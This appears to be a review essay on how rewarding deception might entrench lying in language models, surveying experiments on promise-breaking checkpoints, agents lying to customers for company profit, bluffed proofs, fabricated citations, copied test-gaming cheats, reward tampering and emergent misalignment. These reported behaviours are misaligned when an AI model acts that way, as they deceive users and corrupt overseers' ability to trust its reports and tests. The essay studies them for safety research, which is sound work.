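In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) ran something close to a devaluation test on versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents about the automatic grader that scores the model's work. One copy's documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task and that the company's leadership wants honesty, while the other's said the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed for its task.

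A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when documents had taught it that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% when they had taught it that the grader rewards honesty. The early version's rates were 40% and 24%. Further training had therefore made promise-breaking depend more on the expected reward, the opposite of what would happen if it were becoming a fixed habit. The finding comes from one training run, and in three of the four cases the documents lowered promise-breaking below its original rate, perhaps because they drew attention to honesty. Højmark and colleagues checked whether later versions simply absorb documents better and found that this did not explain the trend on coding tasks.

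Human habits are hard to produce in the laboratory, so models should not be judged as if people clearly met the same standard. de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, report five failed attempts to create habits through extra training. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* notes that in many studies, actions remained sensitive to their outcomes even after extensive training. The warning from Vázquez-Millán and colleagues about weak devaluation also applies to models. If a model keeps lying after reading that lying leads to a loss, the experimenter has to check that the model believed this information and used it when answering.

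### Emotional adaptation

Under a constant incentive to lie, reinforcement learning increases lying without any role for emotion. When the model has two choices and lies with probability p, each update changes the lie rate by an amount proportional to the learning rate times the square of p(1 − p). For the same reward, the lie rate therefore grows about 28 times faster at 50% than at 5%. Growth is slow at first because a reward can strengthen only the lies that the model produces, and a nearly honest model produces few. Its lie rate would rise faster and faster until it reached about 50%, a pattern that resembles a person losing their scruples.

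Many training runs do include something that resists the change. The developer subtracts a penalty from the reward that depends on how far the model has drifted from its starting version. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that without this penalty, the model may exploit errors in the system that computes the reward. The usual measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, in units called nats. For a model that began with a lie rate of p₀, it is:

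drift = p × ln(p / p₀) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p) / (1 − p₀))

If a model originally lies 5% of the time, the drift is about 0.83 nats when it lies 50% of the time and 2.65 nats when it lies 95% of the time. The drift also grows faster as the lying rate rises. Its slope is the difference between the current and original log-odds of lying, which is 2.9 at 50%, 5.9 at 95% and 7.5 at 99%. Garrett and colleagues found the reverse pattern in people, whose amygdala response to a lie of a given size shrank as they kept lying.

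The penalty also qualifies the result about habit. If developers remove the reward for lying but continue training with the penalty in place, the expected push is no longer zero. It becomes

−β × p(1 − p) × (z − z₀)

where β is the strength of the penalty and z₀ the original log-odds, and it gradually returns the model to a lie rate of 5%. Whether lying outlasts its reward therefore depends on what happens next. It stays if training ends, or continues without a penalty, and it fades if training continues with one.

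While lying still earns more reward than honesty, the reward and the penalty balance where z = z₀ + (reward difference / β). *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) says that the procedure "tilts the reference policy toward high-reward responses". With a reward difference of 1, the model lies 95% of the time at this balance when β is about 0.17, and 50% of the time when β is about 0.34. A strong enough penalty would therefore keep the rate of lying well below 100%.

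One version of the penalty behaves more like human adaptation. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) proposes measuring drift from the recent version of the model that generated the training data, instead of from a fixed starting point. Suppose that β is 1, the reward for a lie is 1 higher than for the truth, and each round of training reaches its target exactly. Each round then adds 1 to the log-odds of lying, so six rounds raise the lie rate from 5% to just over 95%. No round moves the model more than about 0.12 nats, although it ends up about 2.7 nats from where it began. The level of lying after each round becomes the baseline for the next. This is the closest the training rules come to a slippery slope, but the penalty is part of the training procedure and isn't in the finished model.

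A real counterpart would be a restraint inside the network that weakens with repeated lying and reduces lying again when artificially restored. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found a candidate in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. In four open models, fine-tuning on harmful examples strengthened internal features related to deception and weakened features related to safety. But comparing models before and after training doesn't show that the weakened features were restraining lies, or that repetition weakened them.

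Even if a model's restraint on lying weakened during training, that would not show emotional adaptation. If an internal signal lowers the log-odds of lying, and lying earns more reward than telling the truth, the policy gradient will weaken that signal because it reduces reward. In Garrett and colleagues' experiment, the amygdala response weakened although nobody told participants whether a lie had worked. A decisive test would reward lies and truths equally, have the model produce many lies, and measure the restraint. Emotional adaptation predicts that the restraint will weaken, while the policy gradient predicts no change.

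### How lying in a game could reach other conversations

So far p has described one question in one setting. For deception to spill over, an update on a lie in a game has to change the log-odds of lying elsewhere, such as in a conversation with a user. For a small update, the change is approximately:

change in z(user) = learning rate × advantage × (1 − p(game)) × [gradient of z(game) · gradient of z(user)]

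The product in brackets measures how far the same changes to the weights would raise lying in both settings. If it is zero, nothing spills over. If it is negative, training the model to lie in the game makes it more honest with users. The size of the product depends on what the two settings share inside the network and is not fixed by the rule.

A habit tied to its context would make the product large only when the settings are similar, for instance when both involve denying an accusation. Self-image would make it large even when the settings are very different, as long as both depend on the network's representation of who is speaking.

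*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives two explanations for why narrow training can have broad effects. On the inference account, each training example is evidence about its author. The model uses its picture of the author everywhere, so revising that picture changes its behaviour everywhere. On the accumulation account, some weight changes that help with the narrow task also happen to affect unrelated behaviour. Only the inference account resembles how self-image works in people.

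### Training examples as evidence about a character

The persona selection model of Marks and colleagues is an inference account, because it treats each training example as evidence of what sort of character would write it. They credit the idea to earlier writers, going back to 2022. A stricter version treats fine-tuning as Bayesian updating. The model has a range of hypotheses about the author, and each example raises the weight of those that predicted it. Marks and colleagues think this version is somewhat too strong for the evidence, but it shows the logic clearly.

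Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of a hypothesis by how much more likely each piece of evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose there is a 1% chance that the author is a habitual deceiver, which is odds of 1 to 99. The model trains on three lies told to someone who wanted a straight answer, and a deceiver is ten times more likely than an honest author to write each one. The odds become 1,000 to 99, a probability of about 91%.

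If the lies are told in a game of Werewolf, an honest author who has drawn the werewolf card will lie too, so a deceiver might be only 1.1 times as likely as an honest author to tell each lie. Twenty such lies multiply the odds that the author is a deceiver by 6.7, which brings the probability to about 6%. On this account, self-image and role framing are the same process with different evidence. Lies change the author's apparent character when they are evidence about it, and a role makes them weaker evidence.

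The example also shows how a role could fail to protect a model. Small ratios multiply, so 49 lies with a ratio of 1.1 each would raise the chance of a deceiver above 50%, and 73 would raise it above 91%. Reinforcement learning can involve thousands of games. However, multiplying the ratios assumes that each lie is independent evidence, and the hundredth lie in the same game probably adds little to the first. The role would protect the model completely only if honest authors lied in the game exactly as often as deceivers do, and in the same way.

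Gradient descent does not apply Bayes' rule, but in a simple case it moves in the same direction. Suppose the model's output is a mixture of two characters, a deceiver with weight w and an honest one with weight 1 − w. Training on an example then pushes the log-odds of the deceiver by

(probability of a deceiver given the example) − w

When w is 1%, one of the unprompted lies above gives a push of about 0.08, and one of the game lies gives about 0.001. The evidence determines the direction of the step, but the learning rate determines its size, so training could overshoot or fall short of the update given by Bayes' rule.

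Reinforcement learning changes the picture because the advantage multiplies every push. A lie that loses the game has a negative advantage and lowers the deceiver's weight. Averaged over everything the model might produce, the push becomes:

w(1 − w) × (average reward of the deceiver − average reward of the honest character)

This has the same form as the formula for lying, with a character in place of a lie. The push toward the deceiver depends on how much more often it wins than an honest character does. Suppose the deceiver wins 60% of its games as a werewolf. An honest character that refuses to lie might win 20%, while one that bluffs when the role requires it might win 55%. The gap is 40 points in the first case and 5 in the second, so the push is eight times larger in the first. A game should therefore change a model's character least when the model already represents an honest person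 as someone who can bluff well in a game.

#### Limits of the inference account

Models behave as though they update on who is writing, at least within a single text. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) describes an experiment in which Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct was told to answer a question as a noir detective, a pirate captain or a drill sergeant. When the model was given the answer without that instruction, it assigned low probabilities to the opening words, but over the next several dozen tokens its predictions approached those it made with the instruction. The paper speculates that this is Bayesian updating. The result concerns text in the context, not changes to the weights.

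The evidence for similar updating during training is weaker. Nadaf calculated the first update on code with security holes for one 14-billion-parameter model, then repeated the calculation with the same code framed as teaching material. The unframed version pushed the model further toward harmful answers on unrelated topics, as the inference account predicts. But the difference was only about 7% of the push that both versions shared. Even ordinary chat data moved the model in the same direction, and the account doesn't explain this general drift. After 375 updates, judges found no more harmful answers from the models trained on the unframed code than from those trained on the framed code.

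Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, question the assumption that training only changes how much weight a model gives to each of a fixed set of characters. They asked models to answer a questionnaire about morality as 100 different people. After fine-tuning on insecure code, GPT-4o gave the most extreme ratings 73% of the time, up from 19% before, and its answers in a given role became less consistent. Fine-tuning on secure code also raised the figure, to 48%, so fine-tuning itself explains part of the change. If training on lies damages a model's ability to keep characters apart, its dishonesty would be erratic and less confined to a game role.

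Training might also add a mechanism that is not itself a character. Marks and colleagues describe a "router", a simple mechanism that selects which character to play. Rewards for lying in games could train a model to switch to a deceiver when it detects a game and back to the Assistant afterwards. This would produce skilled lying with no spillover until the router misclassified an ordinary conversation as a game. The inference account doesn't apply to a network that learns a game from random starting weights, with no human text, because it has no characters to draw on, but the formulas for habit still apply.

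### Choice, memory and outside control

Even if the inference account is right, there are reasons to doubt that it describes a self-image. The first is that people usually learn about themselves from what they choose to do. A student who lies because an experimenter told them to lie whenever a certain colour appears learns little about their own honesty. In supervised fine-tuning, somebody else wrote the lie and the model made no choice. In reinforcement learning, the model does produce its own lies, but the update rule doesn't take into account who produced them. If the context and learning rate are the same, a lie that the model produced, with an advantage of 1, changes the weights exactly as the same lie in a fine-tuning example would.

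An order to lie should protect a person's self-image because the person knows about the order, but it can limit spillover in a model only if it appears in the training text. Developers use this in inoculation prompting, where they add an instruction to the training text that permits the unwanted behaviour. If developers fine-tune a model on lies that another model was ordered to tell, but first remove the order from the text, the lies will look voluntary and should spill over more.

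Memory is another difference. A person can recall a lie years later, feel ashamed of it, or decide that it was justified, but a trained model ordinarily has no record of individual training examples. It may still have some knowledge of what they taught it. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) reviews earlier work showing that models can report tendencies that their training data only implied. A model's self-description can also change without examples of the behavior it describes. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model was trained on statements that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so. If a model has something like a self-image, training on statements that it lies could therefore affect it much as lying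 does.

*A new paper and microsite about self-models and identity in AIs* raises a related objection. It argues that when people reflect on evidence about their past behaviour, this is poorly described as narrowing down a fixed set of personalities. It adds that AI systems often lack the space to reflect, but that this will increasingly change. A system that could review its own records might reinterpret its lies in the game as mere play, or come to regard them as typical of itself, and the formulas above don't describe either process.

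Finally, a mechanism in a model counts as a counterpart if it does what the human mechanism does, however it arose. An outside algorithm calculates the changes to a model's weights, and the model has no part in deciding what its conduct means, but people do not control how experience changes their brains either. A representation of character that carried dishonesty from a game into unrelated settings would be a counterpart even if the model neither chose the lies nor remembered them.

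That reply supports the claim that a counterpart exists, but it doesn't justify applying predictions about people to models without checking them. A model may behave differently where the human prediction depends on choosing, remembering or reinterpreting an act. The predictions in the table therefore follow from the training rules and the definitions of the mechanisms. The last row is the baseline from the human experiments, in which lying depends only on whether it benefits the liar.

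| Mechanism | Possible counterpart in a model | Prediction that sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| Habit | Higher log-odds of lying in the contexts where lies earned a reward | The model keeps lying in those contexts after learning that lies now lose, and lies less as the setting becomes less familiar |
| Emotional adaptation | An internal signal that restrains lying | Repeated lies weaken the signal even when truth pays equally well, and restoring it reduces lying |
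| Self-image | A representation of the model's own character that shifts toward a deceiver | Lying spreads to dissimilar settings along with the deceiver's other traits, and blocking the shift reduces the spread |
| Role framing | Training text that makes a lie weak evidence about character | The same lies spill over less when the text says they are permitted |
| None (lying follows incentives) | A representation of what earns a reward in the current setting | Lying rises and falls with what the model believes is rewarded, however often it has lied before |

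## Experiments on repeated and rewarded deception in language models

Rewarding a language model for lying does not always make it lie much more. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* tested this with customer-service agents whose company would profit from denying customers something they were owed, such as a refund to their card. The experiment separated lies from mistakes with unusual care.

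### Rewarding lies to customers

Before each conversation, the researchers gave the agent the company's policy and the customer's record, told it that no customer was present and nothing was at stake, and asked what the customer was entitled to. They scored only the cases where the agent answered correctly. The agent then talked to a simulated customer, with a private note giving it a business reason to withhold the remedy. Another model, GPT-5.1, looked for false claims, and a claim counted as a lie only if GPT-5.1 could quote the agent's exact words.

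An agent that denied the refund was therefore contradicting a correct answer it had just given. The check is weaker when an agent invents a fee or a deadline, because the earlier question covered only whether the customer was entitled to the refund. Across fifteen models with this incentive, agents lied in 22% of the scored conversations. In 15% of the scored conversations, they lied and never mentioned what the customer was owed.

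The researchers then trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, in three ways. The first based the reward on whether the conversation ended as the company wanted or with the remedy the customer was owed. The second based it on whether GPT-5.1 had found a lie. In both, the model learned from recorded conversations, either by imitating the best ones or by comparing better ones with worse ones. The third used reinforcement learning on new conversations and again based the reward on the ending. The table shows how often the model lied in cases it had not trained on, while it still had the business incentive.

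| Reward | Method | Before training | Trained to favour the company or lying | Trained to favour the customer or honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ending | Imitation | 51% | 52% | 40% |
| Ending | Comparison | 51% | 50% | 45% |
| Lie or no lie | Imitation | 47% | 52% | 45% |
| Lie or no lie | Comparison | 47% | 55% | 46% |
| Ending | Reinforcement learning | 51% | 53% | 49% |

Only the fall from 51% to 40% was statistically clear. Directly rewarding lies raised the rate by 5 and 8 points, but chance could explain both increases. The interval for the 8-point increase runs from −1 to +15 points, so a moderate effect is still possible. The training was also light, with only 50 steps of reinforcement learning. Just 10% of the original model's conversations ended as the company wanted, compared with 49% that ended with the customer getting the remedy, so the model had fewer successes to learn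 from when trained toward the company's outcome. The changes in a larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, were in the expected directions but too small to rule out chance.

Training made the model's lies succeed more often. In control conversations with no business incentive, 41% of the original model's lies succeeded, which usually meant that the customer missed the lie and did not get the remedy. The success rate rose to 77% after the model had imitated conversations selected for lying, and to 76% after it had imitated conversations selected for honesty, so the reward for lying cannot explain the increase.

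The agent had no reason to lie in those control conversations, so they could have tested whether lying had become a habit. That test requires knowing how often the trained models lied there, but the published results give only how often their lies succeeded.

### What happens when the reward changes

Longer or more effective training can strengthen deception, even when the reward has nothing to do with lying. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win over simulated audiences. A 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation. On simulated social media, 7.5% more engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. Deception increased even when the models were instructed to stay truthful. These models were still doing the task they were trained on, so the results show that models can learn deception,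 but not that they keep deceiving once it stops being useful.

In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) changed the reward partway through training. They studied tasks in which a model can prove one answer but not the other. For example, a model can prove that a program is buggy by giving an input on which the program fails, but no set of tests can prove that a program is correct. If the model is rewarded for answering "correct" without proof, it can bluff by giving that answer for a buggy program. Most of their experiments used logic puzzles with the same structure, in which the model could bluff by saying that a conclusion followed from a set of rules when it did not.

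Let b be the reward for a bluff, r the reward for an honest answer with a valid proof, and p the chance that the model's proof is valid. Honesty pays better on average when

p × r / b > 1

Models that started well below this threshold ended up bluffing nearly all the time, but none that started above it did. Bottman and Oblomkov had fitted a classifier to the network's activations before training, and it could still tell the two kinds of puzzle apart in ten models whose honesty had collapsed. These models had therefore kept information about the right answer while giving the wrong one.

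In the most relevant comparison, Bottman and Oblomkov trained a model for 200 steps with a reward only for valid proofs, then switched to a reward under which the original model's ratio would have been 0.92. The model stayed at least 67% honest in three runs. When they used the second reward from the start, honesty fell to between 4% and 15% and was still below 50% after 160 steps.

This apparent habit of honesty could instead reflect skill, because the first phase had also made the model better at proofs. Its p had risen from 0.66 to 0.77, which put the ratio at 1.07, so honesty still earned more reward than bluffing. To separate practice from skill, the researchers ran a control on easier puzzles. In its first phase, they rewarded honest answers at random, at the rate the model's proofs had originally succeeded, so the model practised honesty without getting better at proofs. When they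 then cut the reward and bluffing earned more, honesty fell to 29% before recovering to 83%. Honesty never fell below 89% in a model whose proofs had improved during the first phase.

Practice alone therefore did not keep the model honest once honesty was no longer advantageous. It may have helped the model recover, since only one of two models trained at a similar ratio from the start did so, but these numbers are too small to tell. Because the experiment concerns honesty, researchers looking for a habit of lying would have to run it in reverse, first letting bluffing become the model's dominant behavior and then making honesty advantageous.

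Rewards also shape which kind of reward hacking a model learns, meaning which flaws in the reward's computation it exploits. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) describes training in which some exploits are detectable and others are not. Without a penalty, models learned either detectable exploits alone or a mix of both kinds, but when detectable exploits were penalized, models converged on a high rate of undetectable ones. This does not test habit, which would require checking whether a model that had already learned an exploit stopped using it once it no longer earned a reward.

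Bottman and Oblomkov's logic puzzles were also used to measure gradient overlap, through which training on one question changes answers to another. Training on a puzzle where "it follows" was true moved the model's answers on puzzles where it was false about as much as training on one of those puzzles did (a ratio of 1.03). Rewarding true answers on some puzzles therefore made the model less honest on others. Bluffing increased early on even in some runs where honesty earned more reward, and honest answers fell from 99% to between 84% and 94% before recovering. The two kinds of puzzle shared an answer, which was enough to cause the drop in honesty without any change in how the model represented its own character.

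### Comparing a model's training stages

Many developers release checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at successive stages of training. Comparing them takes fewer resources than training a model to lie. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) preregistered a plan and put 900 questions about law, science and medicine to twelve checkpoints from three model families. Each family had a base model, a version fine-tuned on examples, a version trained on preferences between answers, and a final release. Some questions had well-known sources, some had obscure ones, and some had no real source.

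For questions with obscure sources, the estimated share of answers containing a fabricated citation rose from 5% in the base models to 57% in the final ones. Across all questions, the odds of fabrication were about 10 times those of the base model after fine-tuning and 17 times after preference training. They were still 17 times as high in the final release, so the last stage, which was reinforcement learning in two of the three families, added no measurable increase. The comparison shows when the behaviour appeared and casts doubt on the idea that the final stage caused it. It is weaker evidence about habit, because the rewards in that stage may have had nothing to do with citations.

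Much of the rise in fabricated citations may come from models learning to cite at all. The OLMo-2 base model gave a citation in only 5% of its answers, compared with 76% for the final release, so it had far fewer chances to fabricate one. Each training stage also changes several other things about a model's answers, including their format and how closely they follow instructions. Naboulsi concludes that researchers would need to change the reward during training to show that it causes fabrication. One prediction of the reward-hacking account also failed, because fabrication did not rise fastest for obscure sources, where Naboulsi expected the temptation to be greatest. Adding three more checkpoints did not change this result.

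Changing only the prompt supports a stronger conclusion because the weights stay the same. Asking for citations raised fabrication in the post-trained models from 34% to 74%. Asking for a longer answer without mentioning citations had a much smaller effect. This shows that asking for citations causes the increase, but it doesn't distinguish a model that is only following the instruction from one that learned to fake sources for reward.

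Neither comparison shows that the models were lying. The customer-service study checked what each agent knew, but a model that invents a court case may not represent the case as invented. Naboulsi looked for such a representation in one eight-billion-parameter model. A classifier trained to separate true statements from false ones could not tell real citations from fake ones. A classifier trained on citations could do so well, so the network contains information that correlates with fabrication. But Naboulsi does not take this as evidence that the model knows which citations are fake.

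### Whether lies grow with repetition

If people adapt emotionally to lying, their lies should grow even when the incentive stays the same, as they did in Garrett and colleagues' penny-jar experiment. An early experiment on language models, by Carson Denison and colleagues in 2024, appears to show a similar escalation. They trained models on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious misconduct, and found that this could lead them to tamper with their own reward.

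*Honesty to Subterfuge* (McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues, 2024) repeated the series with GPT-4o-mini. The model was first rewarded for agreeing with a user's philosophical views, then for overpraising bad poetry, and then for marking an unfinished checklist as complete, in two versions of the task. After each task, the researchers fine-tuned the model on its own successful attempts. In a final test, which was never used for training, the model could rewrite the code that computed its reward.

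With ordinary training, GPT-4o-mini never tampered with its reward, though two of the three runs ended early because the model produced too few successes to train on. When the model could see its score while generating training examples, reflect on it and try again, it tampered in two of three runs, but very rarely.

Reflection had a large effect even without training. GPT-4o-mini never falsified the harder version of the checklist in 10,000 single attempts, but did so in 2% of runs when it could reflect and retry. In stronger models, the rate rose from near zero to as high as 97%. This suggests that part of the difficulty was finding the trick, and repeated attempts help a model find it whether or not the model is averse to deception. Some of the counted cases may also not have been lies. McKee-Reid and colleagues note that the model sometimes tried to finish the checklist, although the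 instructions said it was too late.

The researchers also supplied a more serious offence at each step and rewarded it, so the misconduct, unlike the lies about the penny jar, did not grow by itself. At most, the result shows that misconduct spread to a new task. Later evidence on how far it spreads is mixed. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom, recounts that Anthropic researchers found broad misalignment in models that had learned reward hacking. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), however, reports that GPT-4o fine-tuned on reward hacking scored 0% on the paper's main measure of misalignment.

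In some studies, models do behave worse as a conversation goes on. In *Adversarial Moral Stress Testing of Large Language Models* (2026), models departed further from ethical standards over a series of hostile prompts, with DeepSeek-v3 changing fastest and LLaMA-3-8B slowest. But the prompts accumulated along with the misconduct, so either the growing pressure or the models' own earlier misconduct could have caused the trend.

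*LH-Deception* (2025) found that models that needed more rounds to finish their tasks deceived a simulated supervisor more often. But this is a comparison between different models, and the ones that needed more rounds had also struggled more to meet the supervisor's requirements. Difficulty can increase deception without any history of lying. In *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025), deception scores rose as questions became harder, though for stronger models they rose only once the questions were longer. Asking the same question again also produced some deception, but much less than making it harder.

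No published experiment appears to show a model's lies growing in size while the task and the incentive stay the same. The penny-jar task would be easy to adapt to test this. A model could advise a partner on how much money is in each of many jars, for a constant reward, and researchers could record each overstatement in pounds. The model would see its own earlier advice in one version and the same advice attributed to someone else in another. If its lies grew equally in both, the model would probably be continuing a pattern in the text rather than getting used to its own dishonesty.

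### Cheating that spreads through the text

A large experiment on AI agents comes close to that comparison, though it concerns cheating on programming tasks. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents problems in which one test expected a wrong answer. An honest agent could report the faulty test or submit correct code that failed it. To pass, an agent had to deliberately write code that produced the wrong answer, which the instructions forbade. This is related to deception because the code looks correct to anyone who checks only the test results.

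Agents running gpt-5.6-luna cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone. In teams, they could open a shared record of their teammates' work. When the record showed a cheat marked as accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. The weights never changed, so the difference must come from the text the agents read.

The effect was sudden, unlike the gradual growth in Garrett and colleagues' experiment. In GPT-4.1, a single accepted cheat raised the rate from 9% to 86%. The effect also depended on how the record described the cheat. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying by gpt-5.6-luna fell from 96% to 68%, although the agents saw the same code. That line should have made less difference if exposure had worn down an aversion to cheating.

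Agents sometimes cheated without having seen an example of cheating. When the instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who saw an empty record without that sentence. The simplest explanation is that they inferred what the system would tolerate. In their written reasoning, agents often gave the acceptance as their reason for copying, but Vaid gives more weight to the experiments that changed the labels, because written reasoning can leave out the real causes of a model's behaviour.

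Vaid also varied whether the record attributed the cheat to a teammate or to the agent itself. All 84 agents copied the cheat when it was attributed to a teammate, and 72 of 84 copied it when it was presented as their own earlier attempt. Emotional adaptation predicts more copying of an agent's own cheat, since it concerns a person's response to their own dishonesty. The test is imperfect because the agents only read that they had cheated before, and people do not get used to lying by being told that they once lied.

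Imitation explains another part of the results. Every correct solution failed the faulty test, so a teammate's cheat showed agents a method that worked. Most agents copied a cheat even when the record marked it as rejected, which suggests they were not only looking for permission. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a similar case among agents proving theorems. One agent found that it could redefine a theorem's symbols so that an unproven conjecture became trivially true. The system saved every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents looking for useful techniques found the fraudulent proofs.

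Cheating carried over to a new problem, but mainly within the same conversation. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70% cheated on a second problem whose record was empty, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had also been empty. Most of the first group had probably cheated themselves by then, so this comparison alone cannot separate the effect of seeing a cheat from the effect of cheating. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, so the effect depended mostly on the text of the conversation.

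The effect did not appear in Claude Opus 5.5, which reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. A separate experiment used networks of 256 agents, and no work carried an "accepted" label. Cheating spread between neighbours on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second.

Outside controlled experiments, it is harder to tell whether agents corrupt one another. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* notes that agents in one incident were unlikely to find the message board where others shared exploits unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. The messages may have helped them justify what they were already doing. Vaid avoids this problem by choosing what each agent sees.

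### The missing test: remove the reward, then measure persistence

Models have only a weak counterpart of habit. Training can make deception more likely in the situations where it was rewarded, and the finished model keeps that tendency. It is unknown whether the deception would survive evidence that it is now a losing strategy. The closest result concerns honesty, and it suggests that practice alone does little to preserve a behaviour when the rewards change. Bottman and Oblomkov's model had practised honesty without getting better at proofs, and it temporarily became much less honest when bluffing was rewarded more.

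To test this directly, researchers would reward a model for lying until its lie rate stopped rising, then split it into copies. They would stop training one copy and keep training another with equal rewards for lies and truth, without any penalty for drifting from the original model. Each copy would then learn that lies earn less reward than truth, and a separate question would check that it had understood. If a copy kept lying in the old setting but not in unfamiliar ones, that would be strong evidence of habit. A comparison model should receive the same total reward at random, to show how much of the change comes from training in general.

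Experiments have not yet shown behaviour in language models that needs emotional adaptation to explain it. The apparent escalation in these experiments has simpler causes, such as harder tasks, mounting pressure, more chances to find an exploit, or examples to copy. The copies trained with equal rewards could provide a first test if their lies varied in size. If the lies kept growing when lying no longer earned more reward than telling the truth, that would be a reason to look inside the network for a weakening restraint on lying.

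## Experiments that train models to say what they represent as false

Unlike habit or emotional adaptation, the self-image mechanism predicts that dishonesty will spread to dissimilar settings. Researchers can look for this in a model by training it to assert things it represents as false and then asking it about something else. If the training has changed what kind of speaker the model is, those answers should change too.

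### Wrong answers to harmless questions

In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the open model Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers to questions about school arithmetic, trivia, cooking and the rules of sports. To produce these answers, the researchers told the model itself to get each question wrong, then had it rewrite its answers three times to make them worse. GPT-4.1-mini rated how wrong each answer was, and the researchers sorted the answers into five levels. They deleted the instruction before training, so each training example contained only a question and a confident wrong answer.

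The correct answer to one arithmetic problem is 108, which is 90% of a reward equal to half of 240. At the mildest level, a smaller Qwen model set the problem up correctly and then wrote 110. At the worst level, it took 10% of 480 and got 240. When asked where to see the Eiffel Tower, it answered Madrid at the mildest level, and at the worst level it wrote that the tower was floating in the Gulf of Mexico.

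The researchers then asked the trained models unrelated open-ended questions, including the set first used to detect emergent misalignment. Misaligned answers made up 4% of the total after training on the mildest arithmetic errors and more than 60% after training on the worst. In all four subjects, misalignment was higher when the original model had assigned less probability to the answers it was later trained on. The models retained their general knowledge fairly well, so a loss of ability does not explain the change.

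The trained models still had at least partial access to the truth. In open conversation, their answers were about as wrong as the ones they had trained on, but in multiple-choice questions they still gave the true option more probability. Results from a probe, a classifier that reads truth or falsehood from the model's activations, were less clear, because the wrong answers had become harder to distinguish from true ones.

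The worst answers are odd examples of deception, though, because an answer that puts the Eiffel Tower in the Gulf of Mexico is unlikely to give anyone a false belief. Training on more than a thousand such answers might teach a model to sound like a prankster, or like someone who doesn't care what they say. The worse answers are also both more absurd and less believable to the model, so this comparison cannot separate the effects of absurdity and disbelief.

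### One false fact at a time

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues partly addressed this problem by changing one fact at a time. They chose 12 facts that the original model clearly represented as true, such as the United Kingdom's vote to leave the European Union. For each fact, they collected three sets of answers to everyday questions, such as whether a phone plan with EU roaming works on a trip from London to Paris. One set assumed the truth, and the other two assumed the same falsehood.

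The researchers used different instructions to produce the two false sets. For the "instructed" set, they told a model to answer questions on the topic incorrectly, as if Remain had won, and never to admit that this was false. For the "immersive" set, they described a world in which Remain had won, including the consequences, and told the model that it knew this to be true. They again deleted the instructions before training.

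Every model trained on a false set went on to assert the false fact. The models differed in how far the probe still ranked the truth above it, which the researchers measured as:

surviving belief = (average score of true statements − average score of false statements) / spread of scores on unrelated text

A positive value means the model still represents the original fact as true, and a negative value means the false one has replaced it. Among the models trained on instructed sets, misalignment correlated with surviving belief at 0.96 on the standard questions and 0.77 on a second set from the reward-hacking work by Golechha and colleagues. The most misaligned models were therefore those that kept asserting something they still represented as false. The exception was the model trained on Pluto, which was more misaligned than its surviving belief predicted.

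With only a dozen facts in the sample, a standard calculation puts the true value behind an observed correlation of 0.77 between about 0.3 and 0.9, so the relationship could be much weaker than observed.

The immersive versions did less damage on all 12 facts on the standard questions and on 11 on the second set, where the two versions tied for the fact about mitochondria. The gap was widest for Pluto, mitochondria and the largest ocean, which children learn about at school, and almost disappeared for some recent news events. That fits the researchers' explanation, since a model probably represents textbook facts more firmly and a bare instruction to contradict them leaves more of the truth in place.

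The inference account, on which a model treats each training example as evidence about its author, may explain this. A reader who knows that Leave won would take an answer that assumes Remain won as evidence of a careless or dishonest author, while a reader persuaded by a coherent story that Remain won would think the answer was correct. Similarly, if early training examples change what the model represents as true, later ones are no longer evidence that their author is careless or dishonest.

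But the two false sets also used different words, so the experiment did not isolate the effect of belief. A simple classifier could tell the sets apart from their words 89% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 60%, not far above chance, on a fact it had not trained on, so there is little sign that a general verbal style marks the instructed answers as lies. Misalignment rose more slowly with surviving belief in the immersive models, so something other than surviving belief does seem to matter.

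Harmful content is an unlikely explanation. Two automatic filters flagged at most about 2% of the answers in any set of false answers, compared with at least 76% in the sets of bad medical and financial advice.

It is less certain what the training spread. The main tests measured misaligned answers in general, and a model can express hostility to humans without lying. The closest evidence about honesty comes from persona vectors, directions in the activations that track character traits. On neutral questions, the models trained on the four subjects moved towards dishonesty, overconfidence and Machiavellianism, and they moved further when their training answers were more wrong. A counterpart of self-image requires this kind of change. The researchers did not test whether blocking the change would have prevented the misalignment.

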